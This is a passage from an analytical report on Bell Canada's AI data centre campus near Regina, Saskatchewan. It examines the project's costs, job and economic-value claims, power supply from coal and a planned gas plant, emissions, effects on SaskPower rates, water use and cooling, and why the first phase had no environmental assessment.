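Bell itself was more careful. In *Bell AI Fabric to expand nation-building project in Saskatchewan* (2026), Bell Canada announced the plan but warned investors that "there can be no assurance that the expansion will occur". Companies put such warnings in most announcements about the future, so the wording alone is weak evidence of doubt. The list of what Bell still needed is more informative: customers, commercial agreements, permits, any applicable environmental assessments, and a partner to build the power stations.

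The clearest difference between the expansion and the first phase is that Bell had leased all of the first phase before announcing it, but named no tenants when it announced the expansion. In March, Bibic told Hemmadi that Bell's approach was "Build when we have a contract, not 'build and they will come.'" Bell said it would build the expansion in phases as customers signed up, so the campus could stop growing at any size between 300 MW and 1.2 GW.

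Demand could well be strong enough to fill the data centre. Valentini thought in July that any company that could get land and power faster than its rivals would easily sell the capacity. Bell also has good reasons to announce early, since a public plan with the premier and the prime minister on stage may help it attract tenants and a partner for the power stations. The early announcement means people living nearby have to respond to a plan for 1.2 GW without knowing how much of it Bell will build.

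According to paNOW's *Bell Canada announces major Sask. AI data centre project expansion* (2026), the province approved the expansion under its data centre framework, which it had published less than three weeks earlier. The framework has six principles:

- Canadian ownership and a Canadian head office
- data sovereignty
- local jobs and partnerships
- operating experience
- the Bring Your Own Power policy
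- a single provincial entry point for proposals.

This approval means the government considers the project a good fit for its policy, but it doesn't replace any of the permits Bell listed. The RM's zoning vote in November removed one of the remaining obstacles.

### From $1.7 billion to more than $50 billion

Bell's published cost of $1.7 billion for 300 MW is $5.7 million per megawatt, while the published $50 billion for 1.2 GW is about $42 million per megawatt, more than seven times as much. The tenants' chips account for most of the difference.

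| What the figure includes | Total | Capacity | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, Bell's own spending | $1.7 billion | 300 MW | $5.7 million |
| First phase, with the tenants' hardware | About $12 billion | 300 MW | $40 million |
| Full campus, with the tenants' hardware and power generation | More than $50 billion | 1,200 MW | $42 million |

The second row comes from Bibic, who told BNN Bloomberg that Bell's spending and the tenants' hardware together came to nearly $12 billion. The third comes from Bell's September announcement, where Bell said the $50 billion included data centre infrastructure, tenants' computing hardware and related power generation. At $40 million per megawatt, a 1.2 GW campus would cost $48 billion, and the gas-fired power stations could account for the remaining $2 billion.

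Bell's share of the $50 billion is probably small. If it spent as much per megawatt on the expansion as on the first phase, the full campus would cost it about $6.8 billion, or roughly a seventh of the total. Future tenants and the company that builds the power stations would have to supply the other $43 billion or so, which is another reason why the lack of customers matters so much.

Minister Harrison has used a slightly higher number, describing a "$52-billion expansion", according to paNOW. 650 CKOM repeated that figure in its summary of the interview, though its story gave "more than $50 billion". The source of the $52 billion is unclear. Harrison may have added $12 billion for the first phase to about $40 billion for the rest, in which case $52 billion would be the cost of the whole campus and the expansion alone would cost about $40 billion.

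Claims about the project's rank also vary. Bell expected it to be the largest capital investment in Saskatchewan's history. Karadeglija reported that the province called it one of the largest private investments in Saskatchewan's history, while paNOW reported that the province called it the largest private capital investment in Canada's history. All of these rankings depend on money that nobody has yet committed.

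Bell's own planned spending of $5.7 million per megawatt is surprisingly low even for a data centre without chips. The federal innovation department estimated, in an analysis Hemmadi cited, that AI data centres cost up to $33.5 million per megawatt, with nearly two-thirds going to computing equipment. That leaves a little over $11 million per megawatt for everything else, about twice what Bell plans to spend.

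Bell responded that individual projects are hard to compare with averages and that it had found other ways to save. It and Bird are standardising designs and materials and buying some parts prefabricated. The federal figure is also an upper limit, so a lower cost isn't necessarily suspicious, and provincial Crown corporations are building some of the connections to the site. Still, if the first phase ended up costing $11 million per megawatt, Bell would pay about $3.3 billion and wouldn't earn the 20% return unless the tenants paid more.

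### Jobs

Bell's job estimates mix temporary and permanent work, and jobs on the site with jobs elsewhere.

| Type of job | First phase | Full campus |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and engineering, temporary | At least 800 | 800 to 1,200 |
| Permanent | At least 80 | Up to 600 |
| Off-site and community | Up to 750 | Up to 3,000 |

The estimate of construction jobs looks sound. In mid-September, Watson told Cairns that about 450 people were working on the site, and expected the number to reach nearly 1,000. These are Bell's own counts, but a project of this size needs a large crew. Quadrupling the data centre barely raises the estimate, probably because Bell would build in phases, which would extend the work more than it would enlarge the crews.

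Bibic confirmed to BNN Bloomberg that the 80 permanent jobs are spread across Bell, Cerebras and CoreWeave. That is about one job for every $150 million invested, counting the tenants' hardware. Data centres need few people once they are running, so the number is believable, but it is small for a project that will use as much electricity as hundreds of thousands of homes.

Bell's estimate of 600 permanent jobs for the full campus matches the province's. The province expected up to 500 jobs running the data centre and the power stations, plus about 100 management positions at the head office of Bell AI Fabric. At the first phase's ratio of staff to capacity, a campus with four times the capacity would need only 320 people on the site. The other 280 jobs would have to come from the head office, the power stations or a higher assumed staffing rate.

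The off-site jobs are the least certain. Bell based its estimate of 750 on unnamed "industry research". When BNN Bloomberg's interviewer asked what kind of jobs they were, Bibic mentioned supplier networks, services and related industries but gave no breakdown. For the full campus, which would have four times the megawatts, Bell estimated 3,000 jobs, citing "precedents in other markets". That is exactly four times the first estimate, so Bell seems to have scaled it up. This method is doubtful because a supplier or a restaurant near the site doesn't need four times as many workers when the megawatts quadruple.

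The province then made the estimate sound firmer than Bell had. In March, Bell wrote that "as many as" 750 community jobs could result. The Government of Saskatchewan added that maximum to the 800 and the 80 and announced "a minimum of 1630 jobs overall". Only 80 of those, about 5%, are permanent jobs at the data centre. In September, the province said the expansion would create the 3,000 jobs, in security, logistics and maintenance, while Bell wrote only that they could result.

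### The $12 billion

The best-known economic claim about the first phase, a figure of about $12 billion, has been used in at least three ways. In its announcement, Bell projected "economic value of up to $12 billion for the province" over time, including jobs, tax revenue and broader benefits. The same day, Bibic used almost the same number for the direct investment by Bell and its tenants. At the news conference in Regina, he said the project would bring about $12 billion in revenue to the province's economy, according to Wealth Professional.

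Investment, revenue and economic value are different things. Investment is what companies spend on a project, wherever the money goes. The benefit to Saskatchewan is what people, businesses and governments there gain from the project, minus what they give up for it. The two amounts are very unlikely to be equal, so Bell probably used the project's cost as a measure of its benefit.

More than $10 billion of the total is computing hardware, and very little of that money will stay in the province, because AI chips come from elsewhere, mostly Asia. Don Ross, the chief executive of George Gordon Developments, said the First Nation should "have a chance to compete for ...". Local companies can compete for a good part of Bell's $1.7 billion, but they have almost no chance of supplying the chips.

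As a rough estimate, if the 80 permanent employees earned $100,000 each, they would make $8 million a year, or $200 million over 25 years. If 800 construction workers earned the same for two years, they would make $160 million. Taxes could add more. Saskatchewan's 6% sales tax would raise about $600 million on $10 billion of hardware if it applied in full, but it is unclear whether the tenants will pay it. Electricity sales will also bring in revenue, though SaskPower has to pay to produce the power. These amounts are substantial but far below $12 billion.

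Independent studies of the project's economic effects are hard to find. The closest thing is an opinion piece in Policy Options by Beveridge, who declared no financial interest in the companies involved. Beveridge pointed out that the tenants own the hardware and would take most of the $12 billion with them if they left, and found no public term requiring them to stay.

Bell's leases partly address this, since Bell told investors that the tenants couldn't cancel them. But if a tenant stopped using the site and kept paying rent, Bell would be protected while Saskatchewan would lose the jobs and activity that the province had promised. Chips also wear out or become outdated within a few years, so the tenants will have to decide repeatedly whether to keep investing in Regina.

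Beveridge compared the deal with the Australian company BHP's agreements for its Jansen potash mine in Saskatchewan, which will also use about 300 MW from the grid. Those agreements include binding commitments on employment and local purchasing, a structured partnership with Indigenous communities and defined royalties. Beveridge argued that the province got those terms because it had the electricity BHP needed, and that it should have asked the same of Bell.

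The comparison has limits. BHP can't move the potash, and the province charges it royalties for extracting a public resource. Bell could have built in another province, and Beveridge acknowledged that the alternative might have been no deal. But Bibic had confirmed that available power was the main reason for choosing Saskatchewan, and few other provinces could offer as much. The government was probably in a strong enough position to ask for a guaranteed number of permanent jobs, especially one as small as 80.

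Bibic has stressed that the province is putting no public money into the data centre. Beveridge replied that the Crown corporations are building the connections to the site, and that the province hasn't disclosed their cost. Without that figure, even a reliable estimate of the benefits wouldn't show whether they exceed Saskatchewan's costs.

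## Where the electricity comes from

Bell's campus would draw power from the provincial grid for its first phase and from a new gas-fired power station for its expansion. These supplies carry different risks for other customers' power bills, and people often confuse the two in public debate.

### The first 300 MW

According to Bell, SaskPower will supply the first phase from "existing generating assets" under a March 2026 agreement. It will deliver the electricity over a dedicated industrial feed, separate from the lines that serve homes. SaskPower doesn't need a new transmission substation because the site is close to high-capacity lines. However, crews are building a high-voltage substation on the campus.

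Those existing assets include coal-fired units that SaskPower had stopped running. Longo and Hurlbert linked the deal to refurbishing units 4 and 5 at the Boundary Dam power station, which would put about 278 MW back on the grid. They cited Harrison's remark that the announcement would not have happened without coal power. On 21 April, the day crews began clearing Bell's site, Harrison told a committee of the legislature that unit 4 would return to service by May. Workers had lit its boiler four days earlier, for the first time in nearly two years, according to the transcript (Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan, *Standing Committee on Crown and Central Agencies*, 2026).

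SaskPower's published figures suggest that the grid has room for Bell's data centre. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* gives a generating capacity of 6,191 MW and a peak load, the highest demand during the year, of 3,825 MW. Without wind and solar, which make up about 15% of the capacity and may produce very little on a still winter evening, SaskPower would have roughly 5,260 MW. The data centre would raise the peak to about 4,125 MW, leaving a decent margin for breakdowns and repairs.

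That margin depends on coal, which makes up a quarter of the capacity. Without it, SaskPower could count on about 3,700 MW, less than the current peak. Adding the 370 MW Aspen gas plant, which should open by the end of 2027, would still leave it short of that peak. Harrison's remark about coal therefore looks accurate.

The gas-fired generators on the site would provide backup power and help meet the data centre's "peak operational demand", according to the Government of Saskatchewan. Longo and Hurlbert put the generators' capacity at 300 MW, enough to replace all the power the data centre would draw from the grid. Generators that run only for tests and outages burn little gas, but generators that cover peaks could burn much more. It is unclear how often Bell intends to use them.

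Cooling may be one reason for the peaks. Bell is aiming for a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3, so the whole site would use 1.3 times as much electricity as its computers. If 300 MW is the total, as Bell's description suggests, the computers would get about 230 MW. But the two tenants' leases also add up to 300 MW. If the leases count only the computers' share, the site could need 390 MW, and the generators might have to supply the rest.

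### The Bring Your Own Power policy

Harrison announced the policy on 27 August 2026 at Bell's construction site, as part of the province's data centre framework. Companies can build their own power plants or arrange for someone else to do it, but they have to pay for them. The framework's reasons, as summarised by the Regina radio station CJME, are that data centres should not strain the grid or use up capacity that could supply exports to other provinces.

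Both reasons apply equally to Bell's first phase, but the province exempted it. CKOM reported that the framework didn't cover the first phase because it would draw on SaskPower's grid. That justification is circular, since the policy exists to keep data centres off the grid. Harrison gave a better explanation when he said that SaskPower could supply this particular project and the government wanted to get it going quickly. The supply agreement was also five months old by then, and changing it could have been costly.

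*Shaping Data Centre Development*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm Blakes, pointed out that SaskPower has the exclusive right to supply electricity in the province. The policy framework leaves open how that right fits with the rule that companies supply their own power, and whether the province will relax its consent requirements for private generation. Blakes also noted that more than 30 data centre applications were waiting when the framework came out, so the province will have to settle these matters for other developers too.

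### The gas plant for the expansion

Bell wrote in its application to the RM that the power station would stand "at a location further from Regina", according to *Site plan for Bell AI data centre expansion near Regina revealed* (Smith, 2026). By mid-November Bell had not named the location. Its partner, which Bell describes only as an experienced third-party operator, would build and manage the power station. It is unclear who will own it.

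The plant would need more than 900 MW of generating capacity to keep a 900 MW data centre running while a turbine is down for repairs. With 300 MW turbines, for example, the operator would need a fourth as a spare, for a total of 1,200 MW. Even a 900 MW plant would have about two and a half times the capacity of the Aspen plant.

The plant would burn natural gas, and Longo and Hurlbert say that roughly 90% of the province's gas comes from Alberta. If it ran non-stop, the plant would produce about 60% as much electricity as SaskPower supplied from gas in 2025–26, so it would need roughly 60% as much gas. Bell is working on the site and the pipeline route with SaskPower, SaskEnergy and TransGas, which runs SaskEnergy's main pipelines. It is unclear who would pay for the pipeline. The plant still needs permits, and Bell says the work is subject to environmental assessments.

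Bell calls the supply "off-grid", but a plant in another part of the province needs a power line to reach Regina. SaskPower's exclusive right covers transmission as well as sales. Since 2001 it has let competitors use its lines, but only to send power through the province or to sell it to the city utilities of Saskatoon and Swift Current. Bell's partner would therefore need either special permission or a contract to supply the power through SaskPower.

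Tammy Robert, a Saskatchewan blogger and persistent critic of the project, considers this a form of privatisation in *The AI Data Centre-Driven Privatization of SaskPower Is Underway* (2026). Robert argued that private companies already own power plants in the province but have always sold their output to SaskPower. Bell's plant would be the first built to serve a private customer directly. Robert objected that SaskPower could allow this with a written waiver, on whatever terms it liked, whereas Alberta passed a law and has an independent commission to enforce it.

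"Privatisation" is a strong word for a new plant that takes nothing away from SaskPower. The objection about the waiver is more convincing. Other customers could bear some of the cost if SaskPower's lines carry the electricity, or if the data centre can draw on the grid when the gas plant fails. Whether they do would depend on terms that SaskPower could agree to without a public hearing.

Timing is another problem. Rupen Pandya, SaskPower's chief executive, told the April committee that gas turbines and generator sets took 52 months to arrive and another two years to install. On that schedule, a plant ordered the day Bell announced the expansion would start running in early 2033. Bell wants to construct the new buildings between 2027 and 2030 or later. Its partner may already have ordered turbines, or may use smaller engines that arrive sooner. Otherwise, the buildings would be ready well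 before their electricity, and Bell would have a strong reason to ask SaskPower for a temporary supply.

### How much electricity, and how much carbon dioxide

A 300 MW data centre running at full power all year (8,760 hours) uses about 2.6 terawatt-hours (TWh). The full campus would use about 10.5 TWh. SaskPower sold 24.3 TWh to all its customers in 2025–26.

| | First phase | Expansion | Full campus |
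|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 300 MW | 900 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Electricity in a year at full power | 2.6 TWh | 7.9 TWh | 10.5 TWh |
| Compared with SaskPower's annual sales | 11% | 32% | 43% |
| Compared with SaskPower's peak load | 8% | 24% | 31% |
| Carbon dioxide in a year (estimate) | 1.2 million tonnes | 2.9 million tonnes | 4.1 million tonnes |

SaskPower's residential customers used 3.4 TWh in the same year. The first phase alone could use more than three-quarters of that amount, and the full campus could use three times that amount. These are upper limits. If the computers ran at 80% of full power on average, the first phase would use 2.1 TWh and the full campus would use 8.4 TWh.

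The emissions estimate for the first phase uses typical values of 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour for coal plants and 0.45 tonnes for gas plants, and counts imports and everything else as zero. With SaskPower's mix of 24% coal and 48% gas, the average is about 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Wind farms can't raise their output to match new demand, so SaskPower would have to meet it mostly by running its gas or coal plants more. The estimate would still be about 1.2 million tonnes if it used only gas, and would be 2.6 million if it used only coal.

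The estimate for the expansion assumes 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour, typical of an efficient combined-cycle plant, which also makes electricity from its waste heat. Simpler turbines emit about 0.55 tonnes, which would bring the expansion's emissions to 4.3 million tonnes a year. The whole campus could therefore emit 4 to 7 million tonnes at full power. On the same assumptions, generating all of SaskPower's supply in 2025–26 emitted about 12 million tonnes. These figures exclude gas that leaks from wells and pipelines.

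Bell's estimate of emissions is hard to find, and in June Longo and Hurlbert listed it among the things the company had not disclosed. The Pembina Institute, a Canadian clean-energy think tank, warned in its statement *Bell AI Fabric expansion is a missed opportunity* that pairing a data centre with new fossil fuel generation risked higher emissions and higher rates. Higher emissions are almost certain if Bell builds the plant as described. The effect on rates is less clear because Bell and its partner would pay for the plant, although it could still raise other people's costs if it ended up relying on the grid.

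### Who pays for what

Bell says it has neither sought nor received a subsidy, and it has promised to pay for its own utility connections. It also says the data centre won't raise rates, because SaskPower gains a large new customer without building new power plants. In September, paNOW's *Premier Moe says Sask. families won’t pay* (2026) reported a similar promise from the premier about the expansion.

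The Crown corporations' part in the project, which Beveridge criticised in Policy Options, is easier to judge item by item.

| Item | Who builds it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the grid | SaskPower | Bell, by its own account; amount undisclosed |
| Fibre link | SaskTel | Unclear; amount undisclosed |
| Gas pipeline and meter station, first phase | SaskEnergy | Bell, if its promise on connections covers them; amount undisclosed |
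| Refurbishment of the coal plants, $2.6 billion | SaskPower | SaskPower's customers, including Bell |
| Gas plant for the expansion | Bell's unnamed partner | Bell and the partner |

Bell and Beveridge could both be right about the connections, because a Crown corporation can build a line and bill the customer for it. But a connection charge may not cover the work a large customer requires elsewhere on the network. Without the amounts, nobody outside the deal can tell whether Bell is paying the full cost.

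The coal programme is by far the largest item. Beveridge noted that its cost had nearly tripled from an estimate of $900 million in late 2025, and said it was launched partly to support the data centre. In its application for higher rates, SaskPower listed the refurbishment among its reasons but didn't mention Bell directly.

SaskPower's accounts allow a rough estimate of what Bell is worth to the utility. In 2025–26, its large industrial customers paid $899 million for 10.4 TWh, or $86 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the first phase would bring in about $226 million a year at full power. SaskPower spent about $47 per megawatt-hour on fuel for coal power and $26 for gas. After fuel, that would leave $100 million to $160 million a year for carbon charges, power lines, repairs and debt. A 3.9% rate increase raises about $113 million, so a customer like Bell could significantly affect other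 people's bills.

Whether the deal helps SaskPower's other customers depends largely on how much of the coal programme is attributed to Bell. SaskPower is extending the life of all seven of its coal units, which total roughly 1,550 MW, and Bell needs about a fifth of that. Repaying a fifth of the programme's $2.6 billion cost by 2050, at 4.5% interest, would cost about $36 million a year. Carbon charges would add at least $39 million at SaskPower's average rate, and more if the power came mainly from coal. Even with both costs, the deal would probably help other customers a little. Repaying the whole programme would cost about $180 million a year, and if SaskPower had launched it only for Bell, the deal would lose money.

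A fifth seems much closer to the truth. SaskPower describes the coal plants as a bridge to nuclear power for the whole province. Harrison's statement that Bell's project depended on coal doesn't mean that the coal programme depended on Bell.

The price Bell pays for electricity is secret, and it could change this result in either direction. Bell has disclosed how much power it will get, the month of the agreement and the kind of plants that will supply the electricity, but Beveridge found no public power rate and no performance guarantees. It is also unclear whether Bell must pay for a minimum amount of electricity. If it doesn't, SaskPower could refurbish plants for a customer that then uses much less than 300 MW.

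Beveridge would have tried to do more than recover costs. Saskatchewan sells power to large industrial users at a posted rate, while British Columbia has started making companies bid for scarce electricity. Bidding might have earned more from Bell or driven the company to another province.

### What the rate review panel found

SaskPower asked to raise its rates by 3.9% in February 2026 and another 3.9% in February 2027. Each increase would add about $5 a month to the average household's bill. SaskPower's *2026 and 2027 rate increases* explains that the Saskatchewan Rate Review Panel examines such requests and makes recommendations, but the provincial cabinet decides. Harrison, the minister responsible for SaskPower, also orders the panel's reviews and takes its advice to cabinet.

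The panel reported on 28 August, the day after Harrison announced the framework. It endorsed the 2026 increase, which had already taken effect, and postponed its advice on 2027. It also warned customers that the 2027 increase might have to be 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher than SaskPower had asked for, CJME reported. With the largest of those increases, 6.4%, the average household's bill would rise by about $8 a month instead of $5.

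The panel attributed both increases to SaskPower's growing construction programme, operating costs, fuel, falling export revenue and uncertain carbon obligations. It did not blame the data centre for either. SaskPower lost $114 million in 2025–26, which it said was mainly because the province had ordered it to stop collecting the federal carbon charge from customers. That charge had brought in $268 million the year before.

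The panel did connect Bell to the 2027 decision, but its concern was that the data centre might start late, the opposite of most critics' concern. SaskPower's improved forecast for 2026–27 relied partly on electricity sales to the data centre. The panel's consultant thought the timing of that revenue uncertain, so the panel asked SaskPower for updated figures by 2 November. A late start would leave SaskPower with less money than planned, and other customers might have to make up the difference.

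SaskPower's revenue from the data centre in 2026–27 will probably be small. Its financial year ends on 31 March 2027, and Bell expects to open the first hall in the first half of 2027. One 75 MW hall running from January to March would bring in about $14 million at the average industrial price. If the hall opened in April, the revenue would fall in the next financial year.

The opposition blamed the government's choice of coal more than Bell. Liebenberg reports in *Opposition critical of provincial government after release of SaskPower rate application report* that Aleana Young, the NDP's SaskPower critic, called the panel's report a "three-alarm fire" for the utility. Young argued that gas and renewables would provide more power for half the money, and said SaskPower had not given the panel a full comparison of its options. Harrison had told the April committee that the government's plan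 would avoid $21 billion in costs compared with the alternatives. But when Young asked for the plan's total cost, Harrison wouldn't give a number, because the government had not yet decided which nuclear reactors to build or who would own them.

Albert Johnston, who chairs the panel, worried that too small an increase in 2027 would lead to much larger ones two or three years later. On 4 December, Robert wrote in *Bell AI Has Contracts. SaskPower Has A Pencil* (2026) that Harrison had quietly moved the deadline for the panel's recommendation to 31 January, the day before the increase is due to take effect. No other report of the change is easy to find.

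## Water use and the environmental review

At full power, the first phase will have to remove about 300 MW of heat around the clock. Bell's closed-loop system will do this with very little water on site, but it will use more electricity than evaporative cooling would.

### How the cooling works

Many older data centres use evaporative cooling towers, where some of the water turns to vapour and carries the heat away. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. At that rate, removing 300 MW would take 10.6 million litres a day (2.8 million US gallons), or about four Olympic swimming pools. Real towers use somewhat more because operators also flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

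Bell describes its own system as a sealed loop with air-cooled heat rejection. Systems of this kind typically work as follows:

1. Pumps send cool liquid to the computers, where it absorbs heat from the chips.
2. The warm liquid flows through pipes to cooling units outside.
3. Fans blow outdoor air past coils in these units. In cold weather, the air alone can cool the liquid. In warm weather, compressors help to force the heat out, as they do in a refrigerator.
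4. The cooled liquid flows back to the computers.

The Government of Alberta's *How do data centres use water?* compares this kind of loop to a car radiator. The same liquid stays in the pipes, so the loop consumes almost no water once it is full.

The drawback is the extra electricity. Evaporation can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, but a fan can't, so on a hot afternoon compressors have to do the rest of the cooling. Bell's target for power usage effectiveness, 1.3, leaves about 70 of the 300 MW for cooling and other non-computing uses. Google, which uses evaporation at many of its sites, reports an average of about 1.1. At that ratio, the same computers would need about 250 MW in total, though the cooling method accounts for only part of the difference.

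According to Bell, the campus will use city water only for washrooms, kitchens and fire protection, about as much as an office of 130 people. At 50 litres per person, that would be 6,500 litres a day, less than a thousandth of what evaporative cooling would need. The full campus would probably use more, since Bell expects 280 to 500 operations staff, but even 500 people would use about 25,000 litres a day. Bell's claim is believable because the cooling technology is well established.

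It is less certain whether anyone could hold Bell to closed-loop cooling. In June, Longo and Hurlbert wanted the RM to make it a binding condition, because a press statement isn't enforceable. They also suggested measuring the data centre's water use against an industry benchmark of 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. That benchmark would allow more than 2 million litres a day in the first phase, so a ban on evaporative cooling would be much stricter.

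### The remaining doubts about water

Accounts differ on where the water for the first fill would come from. Longo and Hurlbert, citing a consultant's report that the RM posted in April, wrote that the first fill and any top-ups would come from Regina's mains. The Flatlander reported in *Proposed AI data centre may not use water the way people think* that highly purified water would arrive by truck and need changing every 10 years. Bell says the same fluid stays in the system and doesn't need regular replacement.

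The volume of the first fill is hard to find in any published document, but it is unlikely to be a serious burden on the city. Even if the loop held 10 litres for every kilowatt of power, which is only a guess, filling it would take 3 million litres, an amount evaporative cooling would use in about seven hours. The city may yet get a firm number, because its council voted 5–4 on 14 October to seek more information about the campus's effects, according to *Regina council backs closer scrutiny of Bell AI data centre expansion* (Conroy, 2026).

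Bell calls the coolant a "technical fluid" and doesn't list its ingredients on its Regina page. Bell describes the coolant for its proposed data centre at Upper Nicola, British Columbia, as purified water with non-toxic glycol and corrosion inhibitors. The Regina fluid is probably similar, since outdoor pipes there need some protection from freezing. Non-toxic glycol is usually propylene glycol, which is fairly harmless to people, but a large spill can use up the oxygen in a creek.

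This makes leaks worth planning for, and a system with so many joints and valves will probably have some. Longo and Hurlbert asked how often Bell would top up the loop and how it would handle an unexpected partial refill. Bell has since said that regular refills won't be necessary, but a published spill plan or estimate of losses is hard to find.

The Flatlander reported that neighbours worried more about groundwater than about cooling. Many families near the site have wells in the same aquifer, which is under pressure. They feared that deep concrete piles could pierce the soil layers protecting the aquifer and let pollution in. They also feared that the planned wastewater lagoon could leak unnoticed for years if its liner wore out.

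Bell agreed to test nearby wells before construction, keep monitoring them, and repair any damage or supply other water. If Bell fails to comply, the RM can stop construction, suspend permits or spend Bell's security deposits on repairs. Bell also says it will compare its groundwater results with published baselines, but those baselines are hard to find. Crews began testing piles the day after the council approved the agreement, so unless someone had already sampled the wells, there was almost no time to record their condition before work started.

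The biggest gap concerns the gas-fired power station for the expansion, because Bell's promises about water cover only the campus. An efficient combined-cycle plant has to condense its steam, and if it uses cooling towers, it typically evaporates about 0.75 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a plant supplying 900 MW would evaporate about 16 million litres a day, about 50% more than the first phase would need if Bell cooled its computers by evaporation. Air-cooled condensers would avoid most of this water use but make the plant somewhat less efficient. No published document seems to describe how the plant would be cooled.

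The *Formal Request for Designation* sent to Ottawa in May raised the related problem of drought. It pointed out that nobody had published an assessment of the project's cumulative effects on water, and that a closed loop can't create water in a dry year. This objection is weak for the campus alone, because a sealed system needs so little water, but much stronger for a power station that might draw on a river or reservoir in those years.

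### Noise, heat and drainage

The fans and compressors that replace evaporation also make noise. CJME reported that neighbours asked the RM to set noise limits at the property line because the countryside is so quiet that even faint sounds could disturb them. Bell's plans include low-noise equipment, sound enclosures and earth berms 4 metres high.

In April, the RM's consultant promised that sound at the property boundary would "remain consistent with existing ambient conditions", according to a summary quoted by 620 CKRM. The draft development agreement was much looser. It required acoustic assessments before and after construction to ensure that noise didn't exceed 70 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. A quiet rural night is often closer to 30 decibels, and people hear each additional 10 as roughly a doubling, so 70 decibels would sound about 16 times as loud.

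The gap may be smaller in practice, because 620 CKRM didn't report where the limit applied, and noise of 70 decibels next to a fan would be quieter at a farmhouse. The Flatlander reported that noise measurement was one of the neighbours' last two concerns, and that the RM and Bell resolved it at the final meeting. The results of the first acoustic assessment are hard to find.

The data centre's heat has received less attention. Spread evenly over the 65-hectare site, 300 MW comes to about 460 watts per square metre, nearly half the strength of midday summer sun. Hot air rises and mixes quickly, so any warming would probably be slight beyond the immediate area, but there seems to be no published study of this. Bell says engineers are studying whether nearby colleges and universities could use the surplus heat. That would help least in summer, when buildings need little heating and neighbours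 would notice extra warmth.

Drainage matters because the buildings will cover land that used to absorb rain. Longo and Hurlbert put the planned size at roughly 500,000 square feet of data centre space and 50,000 of offices, and say the often-quoted 90,000 square feet refers to a single building. The roofs would cover about 8% of the first site, and roads and parking would add more hard surface.

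According to the RM's summary, stormwater will leave the site no faster than it did when the land was farmed, and will then flow north towards Wascana Creek, which runs through Regina. Ponds can slow the flow by holding water back after a storm, but they don't necessarily reduce the total amount, so ditches downstream may carry water for longer. The agreement required a drainage plan overseen by a licensed engineer, and the provincial Water Security Agency must also approve the drainage, water and wastewater plans. In mid-November, Bell was still working on a regional drainage strategy with the agency, the RM and neighbours.

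### What the Environmental Assessment Act requires

A full environmental assessment would have brought these details together in one public document. Under the Government of Saskatchewan's *The Environmental Assessment Act* (1980), a project needs one if it is a "development". This means that it is likely to do at least one of the following:

- affect a unique, rare or endangered feature of the environment
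- use so much of a provincial resource that others can't use it
- create pollution or waste that no other law regulates
- cause widespread public concern about potential environmental changes
- involve a new technology for using resources that could cause significant environmental change
- have a significant impact on the environment, or make necessary another development that would.

The definition also covers expansions of existing projects. It sets no threshold for megawatts, floor area or cost, so a very large project can fall outside it.

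The developer first judges whether its project is a development, and the Saskatchewan Ministry of Environment's *Technical Proposal Guidelines* (2021) provide a checklist for this. If the project seems to meet one of the criteria, or if the answer is unclear, the developer should send the ministry a technical proposal. The environment minister then makes the formal determination and gives the developer written reasons. The ministry and other regulators can also ask for a proposal if the developer hasn't sent one.

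If the project is a development, the developer studies its effects and writes an environmental impact statement. Officials from several ministries and agencies review it. The minister must then publish the statement and the review, and anyone can comment in writing for at least 30 days. The minister may also hold a public meeting or an inquiry. The minister then approves the project, usually with conditions, or refuses it, and sends written reasons to everyone who commented.

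The whole process typically takes at least a year, according to the Provincial Auditor of Saskatchewan's *2026 Report* (2026). The auditor found it mostly effective but slow to inform the public. The ministry's target was to start notifying people within three business days of deciding that a project was a development. In all eight cases the auditor tested, the ministry took one to six months.

If a developer decides that its project isn't a "development" and nobody in government objects, the public may see nothing. The ministry posts technical proposals online after a determination, but a developer can keep a self-assessment in its own files. The auditor considered it good practice to rely on developers to come forward, and found no project that had come to the ministry only because another regulator insisted. This is limited reassurance, because the auditor tested projects that had reached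 the ministry and could not tell from them how many others should have.

### Why the first phase had no assessment

The first phase is under construction and has had no environmental assessment. On 17 April, three days before the RM approved the development agreement, the NDP's environment critic, Jared Clarke, wrote to Environment Minister Darlene Rowden to ask why. While Clarke was waiting for an answer, the ministry told CTV News that whether a project needs an assessment depends on its nature, scale and potential effects. The ministry also said it had been in contact with Bell for several months and understood that Bell's design would minimise or avoid environmental effects.

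Rowden took more than 200 days to reply. The reply, which the NDP released on 12 November, gave much the same reason, that the ministry knew Bell had included measures to reduce the project's impacts. Sally Housser, the NDP's energy critic, said this didn't explain why those measures were enough without a full assessment (Bamhour, 2026, *Saskatchewan NDP still seeking answers on Bell data centre*). "These are really basic questions," she said, and argued that some four-storey condo buildings in Regina went through a more rigorous process.

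Rowden's reason is legitimate under the ministry's guidelines, which allow a developer to count mitigation, such as closed-loop cooling, when judging whether an impact is significant. A data centre that uses as much water as a small office almost certainly doesn't meet the criterion on provincial resources, though one that evaporated 10 million litres a day might well have.

The criterion on public concern is harder to dismiss. The guidelines suggest looking at whether concern has spread from neighbours to local residents, First Nations, the media and groups across the province. By the time Clarke wrote, a petition largely about water and farmland had close to 11,000 signatures, and people were about to rally at the legislature. The ministry could reply that the design dealt with many of these fears, which the guidelines also tell developers to consider. But Bamhour's account of the letter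 doesn't mention public concern, so the NDP has good reason to call the answer incomplete.

It is also possible that no minister made a formal decision. A published technical proposal or determination for the first phase is hard to find, which suggests that Bell assessed the project itself and the ministry chose not to intervene. If so, the government may have no written reasons to release, and the only record may be Bell's checklist, if it kept one. Bell still faces some risk under the Act, because a company that proceeds with a development without approval can be fined up to $500,000, plus $250,000 for each further day. The minister can also ask a court to stop the work. A fine or a court order seems unlikely, given how strongly the government has promoted the project.

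Bell states on its information page that a provincial assessment "is required before operations". The sentence comes just before a separate promise about the expansion, so it seems to refer to the first phase, which the ministry says has had no assessment. Bell may have meant the campus as a whole. If the first phase did need an assessment, the law required Bell to finish it before starting construction.

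### Whether the expansion can start first

Bell used the same wording in its application to the RM for the expansion, which Smith quoted in October. Taken literally, that wording would let Bell put up nine more buildings and complete the assessment just before switching on the computers.

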